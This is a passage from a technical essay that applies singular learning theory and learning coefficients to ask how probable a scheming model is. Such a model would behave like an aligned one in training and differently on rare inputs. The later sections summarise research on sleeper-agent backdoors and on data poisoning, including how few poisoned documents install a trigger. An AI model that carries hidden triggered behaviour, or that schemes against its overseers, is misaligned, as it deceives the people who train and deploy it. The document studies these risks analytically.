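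For some small networks, one can list all the copies that compute the same function. *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks* (2023) cites a theorem about networks with a single hidden layer of tanh units and no redundant ones. Two such networks compute the same function only if swapping units or flipping the signs of their weights turns one into the other. With h hidden units, there are $h! \times 2^h$ copies, or 3,840 for five units. All of them would normally count as the same mechanism, so among these networks the function determines the mechanism. Networks that compute the same function can differ in mechanism only if they have redundant units or more layers, as nearly all networks in use do.

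Zhao and colleagues describe a result that adding one spare unit to each layer of a minimal tanh network also joins all its reordered copies into one connected region. One could then move gradually from any copy to any other without changing the function. If "neighbourhood" meant everything such a path could reach, it would include all the copies and perhaps other mechanisms.

The restriction to straight lines prevents some of this merging. In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022) trained some image classifiers on photographs with an added small box whose position indicated the correct class, and others on photographs without the box. The first group relied on the box, and the second ignored it. Curved paths along which the loss stayed low connected the two groups, but straight paths did not, even after the researchers reordered the units to match. A star-shaped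 neighbourhood based on the loss would therefore separate these networks, while a measure of the whole connected region would count them together. But Lubana and colleagues define a network's mechanism by which input features affect its predictions, so the two groups also differ as functions.

The connecting paths may also be narrow. Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab (2025), in *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, followed low-loss paths between image classifiers trained from different seeds. The loss stayed nearly flat, but its curvature rose sharply between the endpoints, so moving sideways off the path raised the loss more there than near the ends. It is therefore reasonable to treat the two ends as separate regions even though a path connects them. Finding the volume of a mechanism would still require identifying all the regions that belong to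 it and adding up their volumes.

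## The learning coefficient of different mechanisms for one function

The local volume of a network depends on how large a change in behaviour one tolerates. The learning coefficient, λ, describes how fast that volume shrinks as the tolerance goes to zero. It comes from singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for models where many settings of the weights can give the same function. The theory predicts how a Bayesian learner with plenty of data divides its probability among solutions that fit equally well. It can therefore rank two mechanisms for one function if their learning coefficients differ, which no prior over functions can do.

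### How volume shrinks with the tolerance

Let w* be a setting of the weights at which the loss is at a minimum. The loss L here is an average over the whole data distribution, not just the training examples. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby settings whose loss is less than ε above the minimum. Watanabe found how V(ε) behaves for small ε, and Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, adapted his result to the neighbourhood of a single solution:

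$$V(\varepsilon) \approx c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}\,(-\log \varepsilon)^{m-1}.$$

Here c is a constant and m, the multiplicity, is a positive whole number. When m is 1, the logarithm disappears and halving the permitted error ε divides the volume by $2^\lambda$, so specifying the weights takes λ more bits. A solution with a smaller λ keeps more of its volume as ε shrinks.

For example, if the loss is $w_1^2 + w_2^2$, the settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum form a disc of area πε, so λ = 1. If the loss is $w_1^2 w_2^4$, the volume shrinks only as $\varepsilon^{1/4}$, so λ = 1/4. Making ε 10,000 times smaller shrinks the first volume by a factor of 10,000 but the second by a factor of only 10.

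When the loss is a sum of terms that each involve a different direction, the directions' contributions to λ add up. A direction in which the loss grows with the square of the distance contributes 1/2, one in which it grows with the fourth power contributes 1/4, and a completely flat one contributes nothing. If the loss grows quadratically in all d directions, λ = d/2, and statisticians call the model regular. Neural networks have many flatter directions, so their λ can be much lower than half the number of weights.

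The two-weight network from earlier, which outputs a·b·x with a target slope of 1, has λ = 1/2 at a = b = 1, because one direction changes the slope and raises the loss quadratically, while the other runs along the curve of settings with the same slope. λ is also 1/2 at a = 2, b = ½, although the two versions' local volumes under a Gaussian differed by a factor of about three. Lau and colleagues prove that λ does not change under any smooth, reversible change of coordinates near a solution. λ is therefore less sensitive than local volume to differences that few people would call differences in mechanism.

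The learning coefficient λ depends on the data distribution. If a weight affects the output only on inputs that never occur in that distribution, changing it doesn't change the loss, so the weight contributes nothing to λ.

### From volume to posterior odds

By Bayes' rule, a region's posterior probability is proportional to the integral of $e^{-n\ell_n(w)}$ over it, weighted by the prior, where $\ell_n$ is again the average loss on n examples. Settings whose loss is above the minimum by much more than 1/n contribute almost nothing to this integral. The rest have a volume of about V(1/n), which is proportional to $n^{-\lambda}$ if m = 1. The integral is therefore roughly $e^{-n\ell_n(w^*)}\,n^{-\lambda}$ times a constant. Its negative logarithm is the region's free energy:

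$$F_n \approx n\ell_n(w^*) + \lambda \log n.$$

A lower free energy means a higher posterior probability. If two regions contain solutions with the same loss, the first term cancels, and the odds between them are

$$\frac{p(U_1)}{p(U_2)} \approx \frac{c_1}{c_2}\,n^{\lambda_2 - \lambda_1}.$$

Suppose mechanism A has λ = 1, mechanism B has λ = 3, and there are 10,000 examples. The λ log n terms are then about 9.2 for A and 27.6 for B. If we ignore the constants, the odds in favour of A are $10{,}000^2$, or $10^8$ to 1. With a million examples they would be $10^{12}$ to 1.

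But the constants can matter a great deal. They include the prior density around each solution and, for a whole mechanism, the number of regions it occupies. If B occupied $10^{30}$ times as many regions as A, with the constants otherwise equal, A's smaller λ would outweigh that advantage only once n reached $10^{15}$. A difference in multiplicity matters less. Raising m from 1 to 2 multiplies a region's probability by log n, which is about 9 for 10,000 examples.

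A small difference in loss can also outweigh a difference in λ, but only with enough data. Suppose B fits better than A by 0.001 nats per example. With 10,000 examples, B's better fit gives it an advantage of 10 nats and A's smaller λ gives it an advantage of 18.4, so A is still favoured by about 4,500 to 1. With 100,000 examples, B's advantage is 100 nats and A's is 23, so B is strongly favoured. All these odds describe a Bayesian learner, and gradient descent may not behave like one.

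### Estimating λ

Mathematicians have worked out exact learning coefficients for only a few kinds of network. For other networks, Lau and colleagues estimate λ by disturbing the trained weights and measuring how much the loss rises. They take many small steps from the trained network. Each step combines a gradient computed from a batch of data, some random noise and a pull back towards the starting point. After discarding the early steps, they average the loss over the rest and calculate

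$$\hat\lambda = \frac{n}{\log n}\left[\text{average loss of disturbed weights} - \ell_n(w^*)\right].$$

If the average loss rises by 0.01 with n = 10,000, the estimate is about 10.9. At this noise scale, each quadratic direction adds about 1/2 to the estimate, and a flat direction adds nothing.

Lau and colleagues checked the method on deep linear networks, which have several layers but no non-linear operation between them. The exact coefficients of these networks are known, and the estimates were accurate for networks with up to 100 million weights. They then applied the method to ResNet18, a standard image classifier. Training with larger steps, smaller batches or more momentum (which carries over part of each previous step) gave lower estimates of λ and higher accuracy on new images. In most cases the training loss had fallen to zero, so it could not have revealed these differences. However,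 the networks differed in accuracy, so they compute different functions.

Nobody knows the true coefficients for ResNet18, so Lau and colleagues rely only on comparisons between networks measured in the same way. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) reports that the sampling procedure's settings had to be adjusted before the estimates were numerically stable. With 10,000 examples, an error of only 0.5 in λ changes the predicted odds by a factor of 100.

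### Turing machines with noisy codes

Murfet and Troiani (2026), in *Programs as Singularities*, argue that Bayesian learning can favour one algorithm over another that computes the same function. They call this view structural Bayesianism and suggest that the posterior concentrates on programs that "not only predict well but predict properly". They develop it for Turing machines, whose programs are explicit tables, so they don't have to work out what procedure a set of weights implements.

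A Turing machine reads and writes symbols on a tape, one square at a time, and is always in one of a fixed set of states. For each combination of symbol and state, its table specifies which symbol to write, which state to enter next, and whether to move left, right or stay. A universal machine can run any Turing machine by reading that machine's table, or code, from a separate tape.

Ordinary codes are separate points with no volume around them. Murfet and Troiani embed them in a continuous space by replacing each entry with a probability distribution. An ordinary code is then one in which every probability is 0 or 1. In a noisy code, an entry might give a 99% probability of entering the "accept" state and a 1% probability of entering the "reject" state. The universal machine samples from this distribution each time it uses the entry.

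The loss measures how well a noisy code predicts the correct final state after a fixed number of steps. Two ordinary codes that are correct on every input have the same loss, but their learning coefficients can differ because a reading error that is harmless to one may make the other's output wrong. In the limit of many examples, the posterior favours the neighbourhood of the code with the smaller learning coefficient.

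Clift, Murfet and Wallbridge (2021), in *Geometry of Program Synthesis*, had already linked λ to program length in this setting. Suppose the space allows M states and N symbols, and some correct machine uses only M′ of the states and N′ of the symbols. They proved that the smallest λ among the solutions satisfies

$$\lambda \le \tfrac{1}{2}(M+N)\,M'N'.$$

With ten states and three symbols, the space has 390 dimensions, and a regular model would have λ = 195. If a correct machine needs only two states and three symbols, λ is at most 39, because the table entries it never uses can vary freely.

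This comes close to giving a reason to expect short programs to take up a lot of volume, which the simplicity argument for scheming lacked. But the theorem is about noisy Turing machines, not neural networks. It also gives only an upper bound on λ, so a longer program could have a smaller λ than a shorter one.

### Programs that correct errors

Error correction could make this happen. Suppose a program still gives the right answer whenever up to C of its readings go wrong. A wrong answer then requires at least C + 1 errors. If each error has a probability of about w, the probability of a wrong answer is at most of order $w^{C+1}$. Near a correct code, the loss grows with the square of this probability, so it grows no faster than $w^{2(C+1)}$. Each of the d directions then adds at most 1/(2(C + 1)) to the learning coefficient, which gives Murfet and Troiani's bound:

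$$\lambda \le \frac{d}{2(C+1)}.$$

With 24 directions, the bound is 12 for a program that corrects no errors, 6 for one that corrects any single error, and 4 for one that corrects any two. Correcting errors usually takes extra instructions, so a longer program might have the smaller λ. A ranking by λ could then differ from Hubinger's ranking by code length.

The bound applies only to a restricted set of errors. No program can correct an error in writing its final state, because no steps remain, so Murfet and Troiani choose which errors can occur. Both d and λ refer to the space in which only those errors vary. The bound does not apply to λ in the full space, where errors can also affect the entries that do the correcting. A lower bound on the number of harmful errors also does not prove that two programs differ, since a program that corrects nothing could have a small λ for other reasons.

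### The detectA machines

Murfet and Troiani's main example is a task called detectA, in which a machine must accept a string of As and Bs if it contains at least one A. One solution, here called the stopping machine, starts in the reject state and moves right past each B. When it reads an A, it accepts and stays where it is. The other, here called the erasing machine, also moves right until it finds an A, but erases each letter it reads and moves left after accepting. Clift and colleagues had found the erasing machine by random sampling.

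With three symbols (A, B and blank) and two states, the space of noisy codes has 30 dimensions. Each corresponds to one way in which one table entry can be wrong. Murfet and Troiani ran the stopping machine for two steps on the six strings of length one or two, and counted how often each kind of error could spoil the answer. Let $g_i(x)$ be the number of places in the run on input x where a single error of kind i gives the wrong answer. If H(w) is the squared probability of a wrong answer, averaged over inputs, its second derivatives at the correct code are

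$$\frac{\partial^2 H}{\partial w_i\,\partial w_j} = 2\,\mathbb{E}_x\left[g_i(x)\,g_j(x)\right].$$

H grows at the same rate as the excess loss, up to constant factors, so it has the same learning coefficient.

Of the 30 kinds of error, 24 never change the answer when they occur alone. For example, it makes no difference which symbol the machine writes over an A, because it has already accepted. The other six can change the answer, but three of them do so only on the string BA: failing to accept on reading an A, staying put on reading a B, and moving left on reading a B. The effects of these three are proportional to one another, so they count as one direction in the second derivatives. With the remaining three kinds, that makes four directions out of 30 that matter to second order.

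The count of four slightly understates how many errors matter. Two errors that both spoil BA could cancel only if one of them had a negative probability, so the cancelling directions lead outside the space of noisy codes, as Murfet and Troiani point out.

The 24 harmless kinds of error also illustrate the error-correction bound. If only these can occur, the stopping machine corrects any one error, though not every pair, and λ is at most 24/4 = 6. For the task as a whole, Clift and colleagues had earlier roughly estimated λ at between 3.2 and 8.1, depending on the maximum string length and the sampling temperature, with standard deviations between 1.0 and 3.5. A regular model with 30 dimensions would have λ = 15.

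Murfet and Troiani compared the two machines along only one direction, in which the machine sometimes fails to accept when it reads an A. For both machines, a single error of this kind makes the machine wrong only on BA, and the learning coefficient along this direction is 1/2. The example shows how a program's structure affects the geometry around it, but not that the stopping machine and the erasing machine have different learning coefficients. Murfet and Troiani's general argument allows such differences, and they also relate separate branches of a program to patterns in the second derivatives.

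The result also depends on the universal machine. Murfet and Troiani imagine one that recognises part of a program and looks up the answer instead of running that part. Errors in the skipped instructions would not change the output, so those instructions would not affect λ. Murfet and Troiani do not think a Turing machine has a single natural geometry of its own. To compare two programs, one first has to specify how errors enter when the programs run.

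### Lookup and shared rules in modular addition

Lžičař makes the same kind of choice explicit for modular addition, where numbers wrap around at p. The network scores each of the p possible answers and converts the scores into probabilities. For the calculation, Lžičař uses a softened target that gives the wrong answers some probability. When p = 5, the right answer gets about 83%.

A lookup table stores separate scores for each of the p² questions. Adding the same number to all p scores for a question leaves the probabilities unchanged, so each question has only p − 1 independent ways for its predictions to vary. In total the table has

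$$r_{\text{lookup}} = p^2(p-1).$$

A shared rule uses one list of p scores for every question. The score for an answer y to the question a + b depends only on y − a − b, which is zero for the right answer. Changing an entry in the list changes the predictions for all questions at once, so the shared rule has only

$$r_{\text{shared}} = p-1.$$

These numbers, called ranks, count the independent directions in which the permitted changes alter the predictions. In both cases the loss grows quadratically in each of these directions, so λ is half the rank. For p = 5, the ranks are 100 and 4, and the learning coefficients are 50 and 2. If the two models had comparable priors, the odds in favour of the shared rule after 10,000 examples would be about $10^{192}$ to 1, ignoring constant factors, even though both models make identical predictions.

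However, the calculation compares two implementation charts, or sets of permitted changes, rather than a table and a shared rule inside one network. In the shared chart, any change to the rule must apply equally to every question. If the scores for each question can vary separately, the rank becomes 100 again, even with the same predictions and the same shared rule as the starting point.

Lžičař then calculated two ranks for each trained network, which had two hidden layers of 64 tanh units. The first was calculated with all the weights free to vary, and the second counted only the part of each change that followed the shared rule.

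| p | Rank with all weight changes | Rank with shared changes only | λ if lookup changes are allowed | λ if only shared changes are allowed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 | 100 | 4 | 50 | 2 |
| 7 | 294 | 6 | 147 | 3 |
| 11 | 1,210 | 10 | 605 | 5 |

The ranks were the same for every random seed tested, and every trained network answered all questions correctly. But for p = 5 and p = 7, untrained networks with random weights had the same ranks as the trained ones. We therefore can't conclude from the rank of 100 that training produced a lookup table, or from the rank of 4 that it produced a shared rule. Both ranks follow from the size of the network and the changes Lžičař chose to count.

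In another experiment, Lžičař tested whether one can check a proposed set of changes against a network's behaviour. The tool Tracr turned two programs into transformers, so the transformers' internal features were known in advance. Both programs detect the letter b immediately after the letter a, and they agree at all 98 positions in the test sequences. Lžičař removed a pair of features that a program used and tested whether small changes in their strength could predict the effect of the removal on sequences held back from the fit.

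The relative error was practically zero for the correct pair and at least 0.67 for every incorrect pair of named features. The best of 500 random pairs had errors from 0.009 to 0.058. When Lžičař allowed changes that mixed the two features in any proportion, almost all the random pairs did as well as the correct one in three of the four tests. So experiments can help justify a chart, but the result depends on which interventions one allows. In this case, the intended effect also came from knowing the program beforehand.

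### When λ can distinguish mechanisms in one network

A neural network's architecture specifies which changes are possible, since any weight can vary. For some networks, this makes λ the same for every mechanism. Suppose small changes to the weights can produce any small change in the predictions for all the inputs in the data distribution. Lžičař's results then imply that λ has the lookup value, provided that the network matches the target and the prior is smooth and positive around its weights. Any further weights only add flat directions.

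Lžičař's network for p = 5 has 5,189 weights and biases, but its predictions can vary in only 100 independent ways. Suppose one setting of those weights and biases stores all the answers, another adds by rotating around a circle, and both have rank 100. Both then have λ = 50, so $n^{\lambda_2-\lambda_1}$ equals 1 for every n. The setting that adds may use a shared rule, but nearby settings need not follow it, and the posterior includes them too. A different architecture that forced every setting to use the rule would have λ = 2, but that would compare two architectures, not two mechanisms in one network.

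The constants could still favour one of the mechanisms. Lžičař built a network for p = 7 that used the shared rule plus a small correction that broke it. The sixth-largest curvature of the loss was about 0.15, and the seventh was 0.000014. With 10,000 examples, moving one unit in the seventh direction reduces the posterior density by about 7%, so that direction is almost flat at this sample size. A method that works with that many examples might therefore estimate a λ near 3, even if the exact value is much higher. Such an estimate might distinguish a shared rule from a table even if the exact coefficient would not. But curvatures change when one rescales the weights, so the estimate would lose some of the invariance that made λ attractive.

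When the weights cannot produce every change in the predictions, the exact coefficients can differ. A small network shows how. It has two tanh units and outputs

$$f(x)=a_1\tanh(b_1x)+a_2\tanh(b_2x).$$

Suppose the target is tanh(x), the loss is the squared error, and the data include many values of x. In one solution, $a_1=b_1=1$, $a_2=0$ and $b_2=2$, so the first unit computes the whole function. Changing $b_2$ has no effect, because the second unit's output is multiplied by zero. Moving in any of the other three directions raises the loss quadratically, so λ = 3/2.

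In another solution, the two units share the work equally, with $a_1=a_2=\tfrac12$ and $b_1=b_2=1$. Raising $a_1$ and lowering $a_2$ by the same amount has no effect. Changing the sum of the a's raises the loss quadratically, and so does changing the average of the b's. If one instead raises $b_1$ by s and lowers $b_2$ by s, their effects on the output cancel to first order. The output changes by an amount proportional to s², and the loss grows as s⁴. Therefore

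$$\lambda = \tfrac12+\tfrac12+\tfrac14=\tfrac54.$$

Both solutions compute the same function, and all four weights can vary in both cases. After 10,000 examples, the difference in their coefficients favours the shared solution by a factor of $10{,}000^{1/4}=10$, ignoring constant factors. So λ can differ between weight settings that compute the same function, even within a single weight space.

However, most people would say that these two networks use the same procedure, although one has a spare unit and the other splits the computation between two identical units. We therefore can't tell whether two networks have the same mechanism by comparing their λ. If we had a rule for deciding which settings belong to a mechanism, the smallest λ among those settings would determine how the mechanism's posterior probability scales with n.

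In large language models, as in the tanh example but not the modular-addition network, the weights cannot change all the outputs independently. Pythia 31M has 31 million weights, but it scores about 50,000 possible tokens at each position, which makes more than 500 million scores on just the 10,926 tokens on which Scherlis and Belrose measured it. The argument that λ must be equal for modular addition therefore doesn't apply, and two mechanisms for the same function could have different coefficients. But we can't tell from this which would have the smaller one. A general procedure might have more flat directions because it leaves weights unused, or a redundant one might have more because its parts can compensate for each other.

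## The prior cost of behaviour triggered only by rare inputs

A schemer that is training-equivalent to an aligned model has to behave differently from it on some input outside the training set. One can picture such a schemer as an aligned model with an added branch for rare inputs. The branch has a trigger, which recognises certain inputs, and a response, which replaces the usual output on those inputs. If the branch makes the model less simple, simplicity counts against the schemer, by an amount that depends on which inputs one uses to measure simplicity.

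### Code length and training loss

A branch adds to a program's length even if it rarely runs. Wermelinger's added line, which returns 0 whenever n is below 1, makes the formula program longer even if nobody ever enters a negative number.

Suppose a program answers questions normally unless the input contains a certain ten-word phrase, when it prints a certain twenty-word reply. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, specifying each word takes about 15.6 bits. If neither text has a shorter description, the phrase takes about 156 bits and the reply about 312. A prior that halves with every extra bit therefore makes this program about $2^{468}$ times less probable than the same program without the branch. This factor doesn't depend on how often the phrase appears in conversations.

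Volume measured with the training loss gives a very different answer. Suppose a network adds the following term to its usual output:

$$a \cdot \max(0,\, x - t).$$

Here t sets the trigger and a sets the response. If all the training inputs lie between 0 and 1 and t is greater than 1, this term is zero throughout training, so the response has no effect on the loss, whatever the value of a.

The trigger still lowers the behaviour's prior probability a little, because t has to stay above 1. If t is drawn from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, this happens about 16% of the time, which is a reduction of 1.8 nats. (A reduction of c nats divides a probability by $e^c$.) If the data also included inputs up to 10, a would affect the loss for most values of t, and the same branch would lower the prior probability more.

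### Branches that fire occasionally

Between these extremes are branches that fire in training, but rarely. Suppose a branch has d weights that affect the output only when it fires, and that it fires on each input with probability p. Let u be the distance one moves the branch's weights away from their trained values. We choose units so that the loss on an input that fires the branch rises by ½|u|². On all other inputs the loss does not change, so the average loss rises by only

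$$\frac{p}{2}|u|^2.$$

Over n examples, the total loss rises by about np|u|²/2. To keep the calculation simple, suppose the prior for each branch weight is a Gaussian with standard deviation 1, centred on its trained value. The factor by which the data reduce the posterior weight of this part of weight space is

$$\int e^{-np|u|^2/2}\,\frac{e^{-|u|^2/2}}{(2\pi)^{d/2}}\,du = (1+np)^{-d/2}.$$

Taking the negative logarithm gives the cost of the branch, compared with a network in which the same d weights have no effect on anything:

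$$\text{cost} = \frac{d}{2}\ln(1+np) \approx \begin{cases}\frac{d}{2}\ln(np) & \text{if } np \text{ is well above } 1\\[2pt] 0 & \text{if } np \text{ is well below } 1.\end{cases}$$

np is the expected number of times the branch fires in training. The costs below are for a branch with 100 weights that fires on one input in a million.

| Training examples (n) | Expected firings (np) | Cost by the rule of thumb (nats) | Cost by the full formula (nats) |
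|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 0 | 5 |
| 1 million | 1 | 0 | 35 |
| 10 million | 10 | 115 | 120 |
| 100 million | 100 | 230 | 231 |
| 1 billion | 1,000 | 345 | 345 |

With a billion examples, the branch lowers the posterior probability by a factor of about $10^{150}$. With 100,000 examples, it usually leaves the probability unchanged, because it would never fire in about 90% of training sets of that size. The last column still shows 5 nats because the formula uses the expected number of firings, 0.1, although the actual count is always a whole number.

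The formula also holds only if the inputs that trigger the branch differ enough to constrain all 100 weights. If each input tests only one yes-or-no answer, ten such inputs can constrain at most ten directions in weight space, and the branch's prior penalty is smaller than the table shows.

The learning coefficient λ does not capture this dependence on p. For any p above zero, the prior cost grows as (d/2) ln n as n goes to infinity, so the branch adds d/2 to λ whether it fires on half of all inputs or on one in a million. The rarity affects only the constant terms of the free energy, where it contributes (d/2) ln p, or −691 nats in the example. At a billion examples, the λ term alone would give 1,036 nats, three times the correct figure.

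### Separate paths for separate inputs

The calculation assumes that the branch has weights of its own. Murfet and Troiani show what this looks like in a Turing machine that first sorts its inputs into two classes and then handles each class with different instructions. An error in the instructions for one class can't affect the output for the other. If we group the possible errors into those in the first path, those in the second path and those in the part that sorts, the matrix of second derivatives at the correct code has this pattern:

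| | First path | Second path | Sorting part |
|---|---|---|---|
| First path | any value | 0 | any value |
| Second path | 0 | any value | any value |
| Sorting part | any value | any value | any value |

The zeros mean that errors in the two paths do not interact. Murfet and Troiani call this pattern the geometric signature of control flow.

Each entry in the matrix is an average over inputs. If the second class has probability p, every entry for a pair of errors in the second path is p times what it would be if all inputs belonged to that class. The curvature in the second path's directions is therefore proportional to p, as the derivation assumed.

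The part that sorts the inputs is different because it can send common inputs down the rare path, which raises the loss at the full rate however rare the second class is. Sending rare inputs down the common path raises the loss only in proportion to their frequency, p. Training therefore puts strong pressure on the trigger not to fire on common inputs, but very little on it to fire on rare ones.

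Neural networks do not usually have such clean divisions, but something similar happens when they memorise individual examples. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, point out that the loss on a memorised example rises sharply in certain directions in weight space. These directions differ between examples, so they look almost flat when the loss is averaged over the whole dataset, while directions that many examples share stay curved.

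They used this to edit OLMo-2, a language model with 7 billion weights, by removing the flattest components from some of its layers. The edited model kept 95% to 106% of its original scores on logical reasoning but only 3% to 16% of its ability to recite memorised passages. Its accuracy on common kinds of fact, such as a country's largest city, hardly changed, whereas on the rarest kind, the names of companies' chief executives, it fell by 78%. (Their ordering of facts only approximates how often each kind appeared in training.)

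A memorised example is close to a branch that fires once in the training set, which puts it near np = 1, where the prior cost begins. Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026) make the same point about averages in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, where they note that a direction used by only one example should count for about 1/n as much as a direction used by all n. They added 500 images of random noise with arbitrary labels to about 50,000 photographs and trained an image classifier until it got every label right. When they kept only the 45 or so most sensitive directions in the first layer, the classifier kept almost all of its accuracy on the photographs but less than 30% on the noise images.

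In the last layer, however, accuracy on the two kinds of image rose together as the researchers kept more directions, so no set of sensitive directions there separated them. The separation also depended on which data they used to measure sensitivity. In a second experiment, a tenth of the photographs had wrong labels. The directions in one of the late layers separated memorised labels from correct ones well when the researchers measured sensitivity on correctly labelled photographs alone, but less well when they included the mislabelled ones. Mislabelled photographs contribute to the curvature when they are in the sample, just as a branch does when its trigger is in the data.

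These experiments support the idea that curvature falls as the triggering inputs become rarer, but they also show that networks do not always keep rare behaviour in separate weights. The poisoned CIFAR-10 network also suggests that weights are shared, because its local volume was smaller even on clean training images. When a branch shares weights with ordinary behaviour, common inputs constrain those weights too, so the formula for a separate branch gives the wrong prior cost.

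### What an unused branch contains

If a branch never fires in training, any response it could give is compatible with the training data. But scheming requires a response that serves the model's goal, and the weight settings that produce one take up only part of the volume that training leaves unconstrained.

In the network with the term a·max(0, x − t), every value of a fits the training data when t is above 1. A response with a slope within 0.1 of 1 still takes 3.0 nats to specify, because only about 4.8% of a Gaussian prior with standard deviation 1 falls in that range. A response that depended on 100 weights, each with this much precision, would take 303 nats. This is close to the 345 nats needed for a branch of the same size that fires a thousand times.

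So measuring volume with the training loss does not make every kind of hidden behaviour cheap. It makes it cheap for a network to do something or other on inputs that training never tests. If q is the share of the free volume that gives the response we have in mind, then

$$\text{cost of a particular response} = -\ln q,$$

and q depends on what random weights tend to compute on the untested inputs. This is the function prior again, restricted to the part of the function that the training data leave open. A response such as giving the same answer to everything might have a large q. Carrying out a plan over many steps would probably have a tiny one if the branch had to contain the whole plan.

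A trained model may already have most of what the response needs, though, in which case the branch only has to switch on an existing ability. Choosing one ability out of a thousand takes about 10 bits, however complicated the ability is. *LLM Forensics* (2026) gives some evidence that triggers activate existing machinery in language models trained to switch languages when a trigger appears. The internal features that best recognise the trigger are often not the ones that change the output, so recognising the trigger and producing the response seem to be separate steps in these models. The response adds few bits here because the model already learned to write in the second language during ordinary training.

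An aligned model must also respond well to the rare inputs. If it does so with the mechanism it uses on ordinary inputs, it needs no branch and no extra complexity. If good behaviour in unfamiliar situations required special provisions that training never tested, those would add complexity to an aligned model as well.

### Agreement on every possible input

One can also define volume so that a branch has to be specified exactly whether or not it fires in training. Bushnaq (2025), in *From SLT to AIT*, uses such a definition to limit the errors of a Bayesian learner. The learner starts with a uniform prior over a bounded region of weight space and predicts a series of yes-or-no labels, updating on each correct label once it has made its prediction. Let w* be any setting of the weights. Its cost is

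$$C(w^*,\varepsilon) = -\log_2 S(w^*,\varepsilon),$$

where S is the share of weight space whose log-probabilities match those of w* to within ε on every possible input. Bushnaq proves that after N predictions

$$E_{\text{learner}} \le E_{w^*} + C(w^*,\varepsilon) + N\varepsilon.$$

Here $E_{\text{learner}}$ and $E_{w^*}$ are the expected total errors of the learner and of w*, in bits.

The proof works because the learner averages over all settings of the weights. A fraction $2^{-C}$ of these settings agree closely with w*, and each assigns the whole series of labels at least $2^{-N\varepsilon}$ times the probability that w* does. The learner's average is therefore at least $2^{-C} \times 2^{-N\varepsilon}$ times the probability under w*. Taking logarithms gives the bound. If C is 1,000 bits for ε = 0.01, then over 10,000 predictions the learner's total error exceeds that of w* by at most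 1,100 bits, or 0.11 bits per prediction.

This argument doesn't depend on how the inputs were chosen, so Bushnaq's bound still holds when the inputs change. Standard singular learning theory assumes that all inputs are drawn independently from one distribution, so it doesn't cover a model trained on one kind of input and used on another. However, Bushnaq's bound requires w* to be specified on all inputs, including those that never occur in training, so a branch's response needs the same precision regardless of p.

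If w* predicts the training data perfectly, the definitions imply that C can't be smaller than the corresponding cost based on training loss, $-\log_2 V(\varepsilon)$, although Bushnaq suggests it would tend to be. Any weight setting that agrees with w* to within ε on every input also has an average error of at most ε on the training distribution, so the settings that meet the first condition can't have more volume than those that meet the second. For a network with a rare branch, C could be much larger than the cost based on training loss, since the training loss hardly constrains the branch.

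Suppose w* is an aligned model with a prior probability of 2^-1,000. The bound then limits the total departure of a Bayesian learner's predictions from aligned behaviour, across training and deployment, to 1,000 bits. This would still allow 100 occasions on which the learner gives the right action a probability of only 1 in 1,024, and a schemer might need only one such occasion. The bound also depends on the learner finding out the right answer after every prediction, which deployed systems often don't.

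Leaving out inputs that the model will never receive can give a tighter bound. Bushnaq's example is an image classifier that will never see pictures above a certain brightness. If one wrongly left out the inputs that trigger a branch, the bound would again not account for the branch's response, and it would no longer apply once such an input appeared.

Whether this all-inputs cost is close to code length is an open question. Bushnaq conjectures that a computer program can simulate any network with little extra code, so short programs should exist for networks with a small C. The reverse claim, that a short program has a correspondingly small C in a neural network, is probably false for arbitrary architectures. Bushnaq tried to prove it for transformers that write out their reasoning, but had difficulty making unused weights harmless whatever their values. An argument that infers a branch's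 cost in a network from its cost in a program needs this reverse claim.

### Triggers that researchers train on purpose

Researchers have often deliberately trained language models to behave differently on particular inputs, usually to study security. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to behave maliciously when a trigger was present. As Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) recount in *Conditional misalignment*, the behaviour persisted through further fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, which uses inputs chosen to provoke bad behaviour.

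This is roughly what we would expect from the branch calculation. If the trigger never appears in the later training data, the response does not affect the loss, so nothing pushes the response weights to change. However, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) found that training on clean data slowly weakened one of its triggers. This could happen if the trigger or the response shares weights with ordinary behaviour.

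The researchers mainly asked how many examples it takes to install a trigger. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights from scratch on ordinary text mixed with a few documents in which the trigger was followed by gibberish. With 250 of these documents, the trigger worked at every model size, although the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. It did not work with 100. For the largest model, 250 documents were only 0.00016% of the training text. When the researchers fine-tuned an existing model, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples also made little difference.

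The branch calculation suggests one reason why the number might matter more than the share. Suppose the training set contains k examples of the triggered behaviour, and that having the branch lowers the loss on each by g nats. A Bayesian learner then favours the branch if

$$kg > \frac{d}{2}\ln(1+k),$$

ignoring the cost of the trigger. The total number of examples, n, does not appear. With d = 100 and g = 10, the branch pays for itself after 14 examples, whether the rest of the training set contains a million examples or a trillion.

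Souly and colleagues did not measure d or g, and they suggest a different explanation for part of their results. Their models needed more examples when many of them appeared in the same batch, so learning the behaviour may require a certain number of separate gradient descent steps. In that case, the number 250 depends on how training proceeds as well as on how probable the branch was beforehand. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) also finds that how strong a trigger must be depends on the learning process. In the paper's simplified model, making the poisoned share of the data 10,000 times smaller requires a trigger 100 times stronger if the network's internal features are fixed, but only 10 times stronger if the network learns its features.

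Even for an ideal Bayesian learner, these experiments would reveal little about how probable a branch is without examples of it. The researchers put the behaviour into the training data, so the data are evidence for the branch. If each of 250 documents favours it by 10 nats, together they can offset a prior penalty of 2,500 nats, which corresponds to prior odds of about 1 in $10^{1086}$. Training could therefore be practically incapable of producing a trigger without such examples, even if the trigger is easy to install with them. The schemer in the simplicity argument has to arise without them, because its training set contains no examples of what it will do when unobserved.

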